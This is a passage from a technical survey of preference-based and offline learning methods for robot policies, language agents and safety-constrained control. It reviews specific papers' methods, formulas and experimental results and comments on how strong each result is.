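3. Score each attempt by a weighted sum of three terms: the log-probability that the policy gives it, a reward based on the stage costs, and a bonus for success.
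4. Pair each of the m best attempts with each of the m worst, train on these m² pairs, and start again with the updated policy.

The reward in step 3 is the product of exp(−cost) over the stages. Zhang and colleagues chose a product instead of a sum because an early failure spoils later stages. But this product equals exp(−total cost), so on its own it ranks attempts as the sum would. The choice matters only when the reward is combined with the other two terms.

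GRAPE is not an offline method, because it collects new rollouts in every round. On a physical robot, with 30 tasks and apparently 300 trials per policy, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 32% for copying demonstrations and 39% for applying the preference loss to single steps. Both gains are too large for luck in individual trials to explain easily.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with different cost settings. The table gives their results on the physical robot.

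| Policy | Attempts with a collision | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 53% | 142 | 35% |
| GRAPE for task completion | 39% | 132 | 58% |
| GRAPE for safety | 30% | 146 | 54% |
| GRAPE for efficiency | 58% | 126 | 52% |

The same training method can therefore favour different ways of doing a task, but it improves only the qualities that the ranking takes into account. The efficient version, for example, took the fewest steps but collided most often.

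### Pairs without new rollouts

*Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), by Chen, Jian and colleagues, uses a pairwise loss for a different purpose. Their method, VISTA, is meant to make the policy's actions depend more on the image. When they added heavy noise to the image, OpenVLA's predicted actions changed more in successful attempts than in failed ones. In some cases the prediction barely changed, which means the model was making almost no use of the image.

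VISTA creates its preference pairs from existing demonstrations. A tracking program follows points in the video over the next eight steps and draws 16 of their paths on the current image. The preferred response is the eight-action sequence the robot took, and the rejected response is a sequence from another example in the same training batch.

This comparison is meaningful because the paths drawn on the images show which movement the robot should make. Without them, moving left and moving right around an obstacle could both be good ways to follow an instruction, so it would be wrong to reject one just because it came from a different recording. Some rejected actions may still be nearly right, because two examples in a batch can show similar movements.

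After training on these pairs, VISTA trains a copy of the model on ordinary images and instructions. It keeps the copy's internal features close to those of the model that learned to follow paths, so the policy no longer needs the paths when it acts.

The whole VISTA process is offline and needs no human or machine judges, but the gains are small. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 test episodes and images from one camera, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 76.3% to 79.4%. On CALVIN, a benchmark with five tasks in a row, the average number completed rose from 3.31 to 3.34. A newer version of OpenVLA improved from 3.87 to 4.02. Chen and colleagues did not test VISTA on a physical robot. Its "preferences" are labels for which actions match a movement, so the results are evidence about how useful the loss is, not about learning what people want.

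### Success labels instead of comparisons

Some of the strongest results on physical robots come from a method that uses no comparisons. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language-action model with a procedure called RECAP. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took control to correct the robot. The policy received images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's two arms and grippers, and an instruction.

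RECAP trains a value function to predict how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose it predicts 60 remaining steps at one moment and, ten steps later, predicts 45. The robot used ten steps but reduced the estimate by 15, so the advantage of its actions is 5. If the later prediction were 55, the advantage would be −5.

The system then adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. It labels human corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts. The policy learns to copy both good and bad actions, each paired with its label. When the robot is working, the input always includes "Advantage: positive".

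RECAP first trains offline on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then alternates between collecting new attempts at a task and training offline on everything collected so far for that task. On the hardest tasks, which were making espresso and folding varied laundry, this more than doubled successes per hour and at least halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

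*OVOGO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026), a successor to RECAP, makes more use of each fixed dataset. RECAP learns only from recorded actions, whereas OVOGO also samples new actions from the current policy, scores them with a learned value function and trains the policy towards the better ones. This requires no new physical attempts.

The value function was trained only on the results of recorded actions, so it may give nearly the same score to all new ones. OVOGO therefore adds artificial comparisons. In a successful attempt, the recorded action should score highest, followed by a slightly altered version, a strongly altered version and a random action. In a failed attempt, the recorded action only has to score higher than a random one. The loss stops pushing two scores apart once they differ by 1, the highest possible return.

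In the physical test, a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand stacked blocks. Training was fully offline, using 50 demonstrations and 100 attempts by the initial policy. In 20 trials each, the initial policy succeeded 9 times, RECAP 13 and OVOGO 16. OVOGO's lead over RECAP could easily be due to chance. The RECAP result comes from a reimplementation on an older model, so it is weak evidence of how the full π\*0.6 system would perform.

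### What comparisons add

An experiment with OVOGO in simulation separated the effects of comparisons and returns. The table gives success rates on two benchmarks.

| What trained the value function | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy, no further training | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Returns only | 61.0% | 72.4% |
| Comparisons only | 55.9% | 53.3% |
| Both | 68.2% | 78.4% |

Comparisons alone made the policy worse, but returns were much more useful when combined with comparisons. Returns indicate whether a situation tends to lead to success, and comparisons help rank similar actions within that situation. However, Yang and colleagues generated these comparisons from a rule, so human preferences might not have the same effect.

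GRAPE compared richer rankings with success labels in simulation. Copying demonstrations gave an average success rate of 27.5%. Training on random pairs of one success and one failure raised it to 34.6%, and ranking attempts with all three terms raised it to 43.1%. Success labels alone therefore gave nearly half of the improvement, and the rest came from choosing pairs with information about how well the robot did the task.

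Besides using comparisons, another way to learn more from a failed attempt is to judge its parts separately. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides recordings at the moments when the gripper opens or closes. For failed attempts, a vision-language model judges whether each part achieved its goal, so an attempt that grasps a bottle and then drops it gets credit for the grasp. Training is fully offline, and in simulation the method improved on copying demonstrations.

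For a task with a clear outcome, success labels and a good value function may be enough. The labels are simple to collect because a person makes only one judgement per attempt. RECAP's reward also already favours faster attempts. Comparisons add more when two successful attempts differ in a way that matters to people, such as how close the robot came to knocking something over. GRAPE's safety results support this, although its rankings came from cost functions. None of these studies tests human comparisons against human success labels on the same recordings, which would be the most direct way to measure what preferences add.

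### Carrying preferences over to new tasks

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) uses human comparisons from a few source tasks to train a policy for another task that has no human labels. Reusing comparisons in this way would make collecting them easier to justify. People with some experience of robots labelled 100 pairs for each source task, and most experiments used two or three source tasks.

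The offline stage trains a network that turns each segment into a list of numbers. The difference between two segments' lists represents the comparison between them. A second network compresses these differences. Its training encourages comparisons from different tasks to have similar distributions while preserving information about which segment was preferred. A reward model learns from the same preference labels.

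The policy then trains on the new task in a simulator, so this stage is online. The method pairs segments from the new rollouts and matches each pair to human comparisons from the source tasks. Like the video-based method VOTP, it uses optimal transport, but it matches whole comparisons across tasks instead of clips within one task.

Suppose the method matches a new pair with a weight of 0.06 to comparisons that the first segment won and 0.02 to comparisons that the second won. The first segment has 75% of the total weight, so the method labels it as preferred. The method then multiplies this share by a factor that is smaller when the new pair looks less like the source comparisons. If the second network reconstructs the pair with the average error for source comparisons, the factor is e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the label's final weight is 0.75 × 0.37 = 0.28. The reward model continues training on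 these weighted labels while the policy learns from its rewards.

PrefO2O was tested in simulation on seven robot-arm tasks and one walking task, with five training runs each. It matched or outperformed a policy trained with labels computed from the new task's true reward. That baseline learned its reward model from scratch, while PrefO2O started with one from the source tasks. When the source tasks used a different robot, the success rate fell by 5 to 15 percentage points.

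The results for another baseline, RL-VLM-F, are hard to interpret. Its reported label accuracy collapsed when the source tasks came from a different robot, but this change should not have affected it, because RL-VLM-F labels the new task directly and needs no source tasks.

Evidence from physical robots is much more limited. Wang and colleagues trained policies in simulation with randomly varied physics, then ran them on a Kinova arm without further learning. The policies received object positions as numbers, estimated using two cameras. Each policy had ten trials per task.

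| Task | PrefO2O | PEARL, an earlier transfer method |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers did not test the same arm with a policy trained on the true reward, so we can't tell whether the remaining failures came from the transferred preferences or from the move out of simulation.

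The information that transfers between tasks seems to be mostly general. In the compressed comparisons, the direction separating winners from losers was most strongly related to how far the gripper had moved towards the object. It was also related to how direct the path was and, more weakly, to how smooth the motion was. Many tasks share these qualities. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when a preference depends on something absent from all the source tasks, such as keeping a full cup upright.

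## Dialogue, software agents and safety-constrained control

Researchers also use human preference comparisons to train systems that act through text, such as chatbots and programs that search websites or run code. Whether these systems have the same long-horizon problems as robots depends on what counts as one action.

### From one reply to a conversation

Ordinary preference training for chatbots treats a complete reply as one action. The reply does not affect the next prompt in the data, so a bad reply cannot lead the policy to unfamiliar prompts where its mistakes would accumulate, and training does not need to propagate value backwards through time. The policy may still write replies unlike any in the dataset.

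The mathematics is also simpler. In direct preference optimization (DPO), both replies answer the same prompt, so the terms that depend only on the prompt cancel.

If a travel assistant guesses the dates of a trip instead of asking, the user's next message is an annoyed correction, which recordings of competent assistants rarely contain. A software agent has the same problem when a bad search query returns a page of useless results. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that two recordings pass through different states after the first turn, so the state-dependent terms no longer cancel turn by turn.

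They can still cancel along a whole trajectory. Without discounting, the total reward is

V\*(start) + β Σ log [π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)] + luck,

where β sets how strongly the reference policy π_ref restrains the policy, and luck is the sum of the differences between the value of each state reached and its expected value beforehand. Two trajectories with the same starting point share the first term. If actions have certain outcomes, luck is zero, and comparing the sums of log-ratios is correct. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives such a loss for models that use tools, and notes that it is valid only for deterministic transitions.

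Running a calculation usually meets this condition, but talking to a person does not. Suppose a clear question gets a useful answer half the time, which leads to a state worth 8, and otherwise gets a vague answer, which leads to a state worth 4. The expected value is 6, so luck adds or subtracts 2, and the loss treats that difference as an effect of the assistant's words. This matters if the labels depend on how the conversation turned out. If people judge by regret, luck does not affect their preferences, and the same loss is also valid when outcomes are random.

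### Learning from an agent's failures

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, applied a trajectory-level loss to language agents. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), has four steps:

1. Train a language model to copy expert trajectories, including the reasoning written before each action.
2. Let this agent attempt every training task once.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert trajectory for the same task, and prefer the one with the higher final reward. Discard ties.
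4. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, then repeat from step 2 with the new agent.

Step 4 applies the DPO loss to whole trajectories instead of single replies. A trajectory's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. It excludes text from the website or simulator, because the agent did not choose that text.

The three test environments were a simulated online shop (WebShop), elementary science experiments in text (ScienceWorld) and household tasks in text (ALFWorld). Expert trajectories averaged 5 to 14 turns. The table gives average rewards out of 100 for a model with seven billion parameters. "New" tasks differ from the training tasks in important ways, such as boiling lead instead of water.

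| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying experts | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Copying experts and the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO improved most on the new science tasks, where copying the agent's own successes hardly helped. Failed attempts therefore seem to contain useful information that successes lack. But the labels came from the environments' rewards, not from people, and ETO is not strictly offline because every round required new rollouts.

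ETO's performance peaked after two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and after one on ALFWorld, where further rounds made the agent worse than one trained only to copy experts. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round reused the same tasks and expert trajectories. ETO also needed an agent that was already competent. On WebShop, an agent with no expert training scored 17.9, and ETO alone lowered this to 12.5.

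Finer comparisons were harder to use. In one WebShop test, the researchers compared single actions and judged each by the final reward, which is a poor label for one action because it arrives several turns later. With the same training settings as before, the score fell to 8.3, and gentler settings raised it only to 62.8.

### Attempts of different lengths

Failed agents often repeat themselves, so the rejected trajectory may be much longer than the preferred one. Shi and colleagues designed DMPO to handle this. It applies the constraint on the policy to how often the agent reaches each state and action, which leaves the same unknown constant at every step. A constant of 0.5 would add 2.5 to the sum over a five-turn trajectory and 7.5 to the sum over a fifteen-turn one. DMPO takes a weighted average over the steps instead, so the constant is 0.5 for both and cancels when the trajectories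 are compared.

The resulting loss is the trajectory-level DPO loss with each turn's log-ratio multiplied by

φ(t, T) = γᵗ (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ),

where T is the number of turns. With five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Early actions count most, which helps if a failed attempt ends in meaningless repetition but gives little weight to a decisive mistake near the end. The derivation is also only approximate for language agents. Their states contain the whole history, so the distribution of states and actions that it treats as optimal may be impossible to reach.

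On WebShop, DMPO scored 70.1 and a rerun of ETO scored 69.8. On ScienceWorld, DMPO led the rerun by 72.4 to 68.5 on familiar tasks and by 61.7 to 61.1 on new ones. However, Song and colleagues originally reported 73.8 and 65.0 for ETO on those two sets of tasks, so DMPO's lead on ScienceWorld depends on the rerun's lower scores. Better evidence for DMPO comes from a test in which researchers varied the length of noisy rejected trajectories. Ordinary DPO got rapidly worse as these trajectories grew longer, while DMPO stayed fairly stable.

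Later work has kept the trajectory-level loss. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) adds a term that trains the agent to imitate the winning episodes. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses the loss to train a planner that calls tools, but describes it as only coarse supervision for reasoning over many turns. The limitation again comes from having one label per trajectory, and ETO's failed experiment with single actions shows why it is hard to avoid.

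### Offline and on-policy training with the same loss

Language models are convenient for measuring what is lost by training without new rollouts, because replies are easy to generate and a program can label them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started each training run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same prompts, source of labels and DPO loss. They varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the replies, from never in the offline version to after every training step in the fully online version.

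For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For general instructions, a reward model scored several replies, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model.

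| Generating model | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never updated (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Updated every step (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

In mathematics, offline training gave 56% of the improvement that online training did. On AlpacaEval it gave 46% with one judge and only 24% with the other. Training didn't have to be fully online, though, since updating the generating model every 100 steps in mathematics gave a score of 58.9%, as good as updating it every step.

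The comparison isolates the effect of the replies' age well but not perfectly, because the reference policy in the DPO loss stayed fixed in some runs and changed with the generating model in others. When it changes, the penalty for moving away from the original model weakens over time, which could account for some of the gap. The offline setup was also favourable, since the data came from the same model that the researchers then trained. An old dataset written by people or by a different model might cover the new policy's replies less well.

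### How far coverage explains the gap

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. Training on a first batch of labels moves the policy closer to the target policy, so its next replies cover the target better and their labels are more informative. Repeating this shrinks the error quickly, without any special effort to explore.

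Let C be a coverage coefficient for the starting model, R a limit on how far the target policy can be from it, and ε the tolerable error. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, an offline learner needs at least C/ε² labels in the worst case. An on-policy learner needs about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with the larger of C and R²/ε² labels. With C = 1,100, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 110,000 labels offline and about 21,000 on-policy (4.25 rounds of 4,900).

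Both learners need roughly C labels before they can make progress. If the starting model almost never writes a good reply, sampling more of its replies won't quickly help. Kim and colleagues also show that mixing on-policy replies with a carefully designed fixed set removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. Offline data can therefore be very valuable if chosen for coverage. The theory covers single replies, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and policies with a simple linear form.

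The experiment of Lanchantin and colleagues fits this explanation. Replies that are 100 updates old still resemble what the current policy writes, whereas replies from the original model resemble it less and less as training continues. Errors in a reward model can't explain the gap on mathematics tasks, because a program checked those answers. A 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues, summarised in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), also found that offline training produced models that were better at telling which of two replies was preferred but worse at writing replies. So the offline models had learned from the recorded pairs, but this did not carry over to the replies they wrote.

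In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a model had to adjust sound settings in conversation and give its answer in a strict format. With a weak penalty for leaving the reference policy, offline DPO had trouble keeping to the format, because its loss used only the two recorded replies and left the probabilities of all others unsupervised. An online algorithm penalised each badly formatted reply as soon as the model wrote it. The two algorithms used different losses, so the comparison illustrates the problem without measuring it.

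None of these experiments varied coverage alone, so it is unknown how much of the gap coverage explains. Coverage also can't explain errors that persist when training is online. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) argues that on-policy sampling closes the coverage gap as the number of samples grows but doesn't remove bias in the labeling model. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online training on the reward model's scores raised AlpacaEval win rates but lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

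If new replies can't be labeled, an algorithm can try to correct for the distribution shift. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights the recorded pairs to estimate the effect of training on the current policy's replies. Reweighting can help only with replies in the dataset.

### Separate labels for success and safety

A robot or a car can do a task well and still be dangerous. If people have to combine performance and safety in one preference, the algorithm can't tell whether they rejected a driving segment because the car was slow or because it nearly hit someone. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* therefore has people label separately which of two segments does the task better and whether each segment is safe.

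Its method, PreSa, learns from the preferences with the version of contrastive preference learning (CPL) that includes a reference policy. For the safety labels, it gives each segment a score

ψ = Σ γᵗ β log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)],

and compares this with the average score z of the recorded segments. The probability that the policy classifies the segment correctly is

logistic( y × (ψ − z) ),

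where y is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one. If ψ = 1.5 and z = 0.5, the probability is 73% for a safe segment and 27% for an unsafe one. Training makes the policy more likely to take the actions in safe segments and less likely to take those in unsafe ones.

PreSa minimises the preference loss while requiring the average probability of a correct classification to be at least δ, usually 0.9 or 0.95. The weight on safety is a multiplier that grows while the average is below δ and shrinks when it is above, so nobody has to choose a fixed trade-off. PreSa doesn't fit a reward model or a cost model.

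The condition applies only to recorded segments. A theorem in the paper shows that the average is likely to be similar on new segments from the same source. The paper presents this as assurance that the policy will be safe in use, but a deployed policy produces its own segments, so the theorem does not account for distribution shift, the main difficulty of offline learning.

The main experiments used 38 simulated control and driving tasks, with 10,000 pairs of segments for each. The labels came from the simulators' rewards and costs. For each method, the table shows the number of tasks on which its average cost stayed within the limit, and its average reward on a scale where 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest returns in the data.

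| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 31 of 38 | 0.30 |
| Copying segments labelled safe | 21 of 38 | 0.34 |
| Fitted reward and cost models | 12 of 38 | 0.37 |
| Copying complete trajectories whose true cost was within the limit | 31 of 38 | 0.33 |

PreSa was much safer than the other methods that learned from segment labels, but it earned less reward. Copying complete safe trajectories was just as safe and earned slightly more reward than PreSa, without using any preferences. This method used the true costs only to decide whether each trajectory was safe, which a person could also judge. On data like these, labelling whole trajectories as safe or unsafe and copying the safe ones would be a strong alternative to PreSa.

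Unsafe segments still help the policy learn the task. Removing every pair whose preferred segment was unsafe reduced PreSa's average reward on eight of the tasks from 0.41 to 0.05. Part of the drop may be due to having less data, since most segments were unsafe in several of these tasks.

People supplied the labels for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. They judged task success, safety and overall quality in separate sessions, so that one answer would not influence the next. People also judged the final policies without knowing which method produced each drive.

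| Method | Safe drives | Task success relative to PreSa |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, separate labels | 85% | 1.00 |
| CPL, overall preferences | 77% | 0.91 |
| Fitted reward and cost models | 63% | 0.87 |

With 30 drives per task, PreSa's safety lead over CPL is about five drives in 60, which could easily be due to chance. PreSa also received three answers for each pair of segments, one preference and two safety labels, whereas CPL received one. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that asking about preference and safety separately works better when people give the same number of answers.

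### Making an existing policy safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that already does its task well but ignores safety, then trains it offline on 100 safe, high-reward trajectories and 20 unsafe ones.

DPO needs two actions from the same state, which recordings rarely contain. PREFINE samples the second action from the current policy without carrying it out. It treats the recorded action as the preferred one if the trajectory is safe, and the sampled action as the preferred one if the trajectory is unsafe. If the recorded driver brakes safely and the sampled action is to accelerate, training favours braking. But if the recorded driver overtakes dangerously and the sampled action is even worse, training favours the worse action. Verma and colleagues accept this noise, and add a term that trains the policy to imitate the safe trajectories, to keep the sampled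 actions reasonable.

PREFINE was tested on 12 simulated tasks. Simulator costs determined which trajectories were safe, so people supplied no labels. The table shows results averaged over the tasks. SafeDICE is an earlier method that imitates the distribution of safe behaviour.

| Policy | Reward | Cost (limit 1) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 of 12 |
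| Copying the safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 of 12 |
| Preference learning without the copying term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 of 12 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 of 12 |

PREFINE had the lowest cost and the highest reward of the four methods for making the policy safer. Verma and colleagues write that it maintains the starting policy's performance, but reward fell on 11 of the 12 tasks, sometimes by a lot. On a task where a ball has to move fast, it fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

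Copying safe trajectories worked less well here than in the PreSa experiments, perhaps because the policy had only 100 to copy. PREFINE also stayed within the limit on three speed-limited running and swimming tasks where PreSa exceeded it. But the two methods start with different information, because PREFINE uses the true reward to select recordings for both its starting policy and its safe examples.

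Verma and colleagues suggest autonomous driving and surgery as applications, since people may find it easier to say which of two operations was safer than to put a number on the risk, but they tested neither. The sepsis experiment by Pace and colleagues doesn't provide that test for medicine, because its patients were simulated and its labels came from a known reward.
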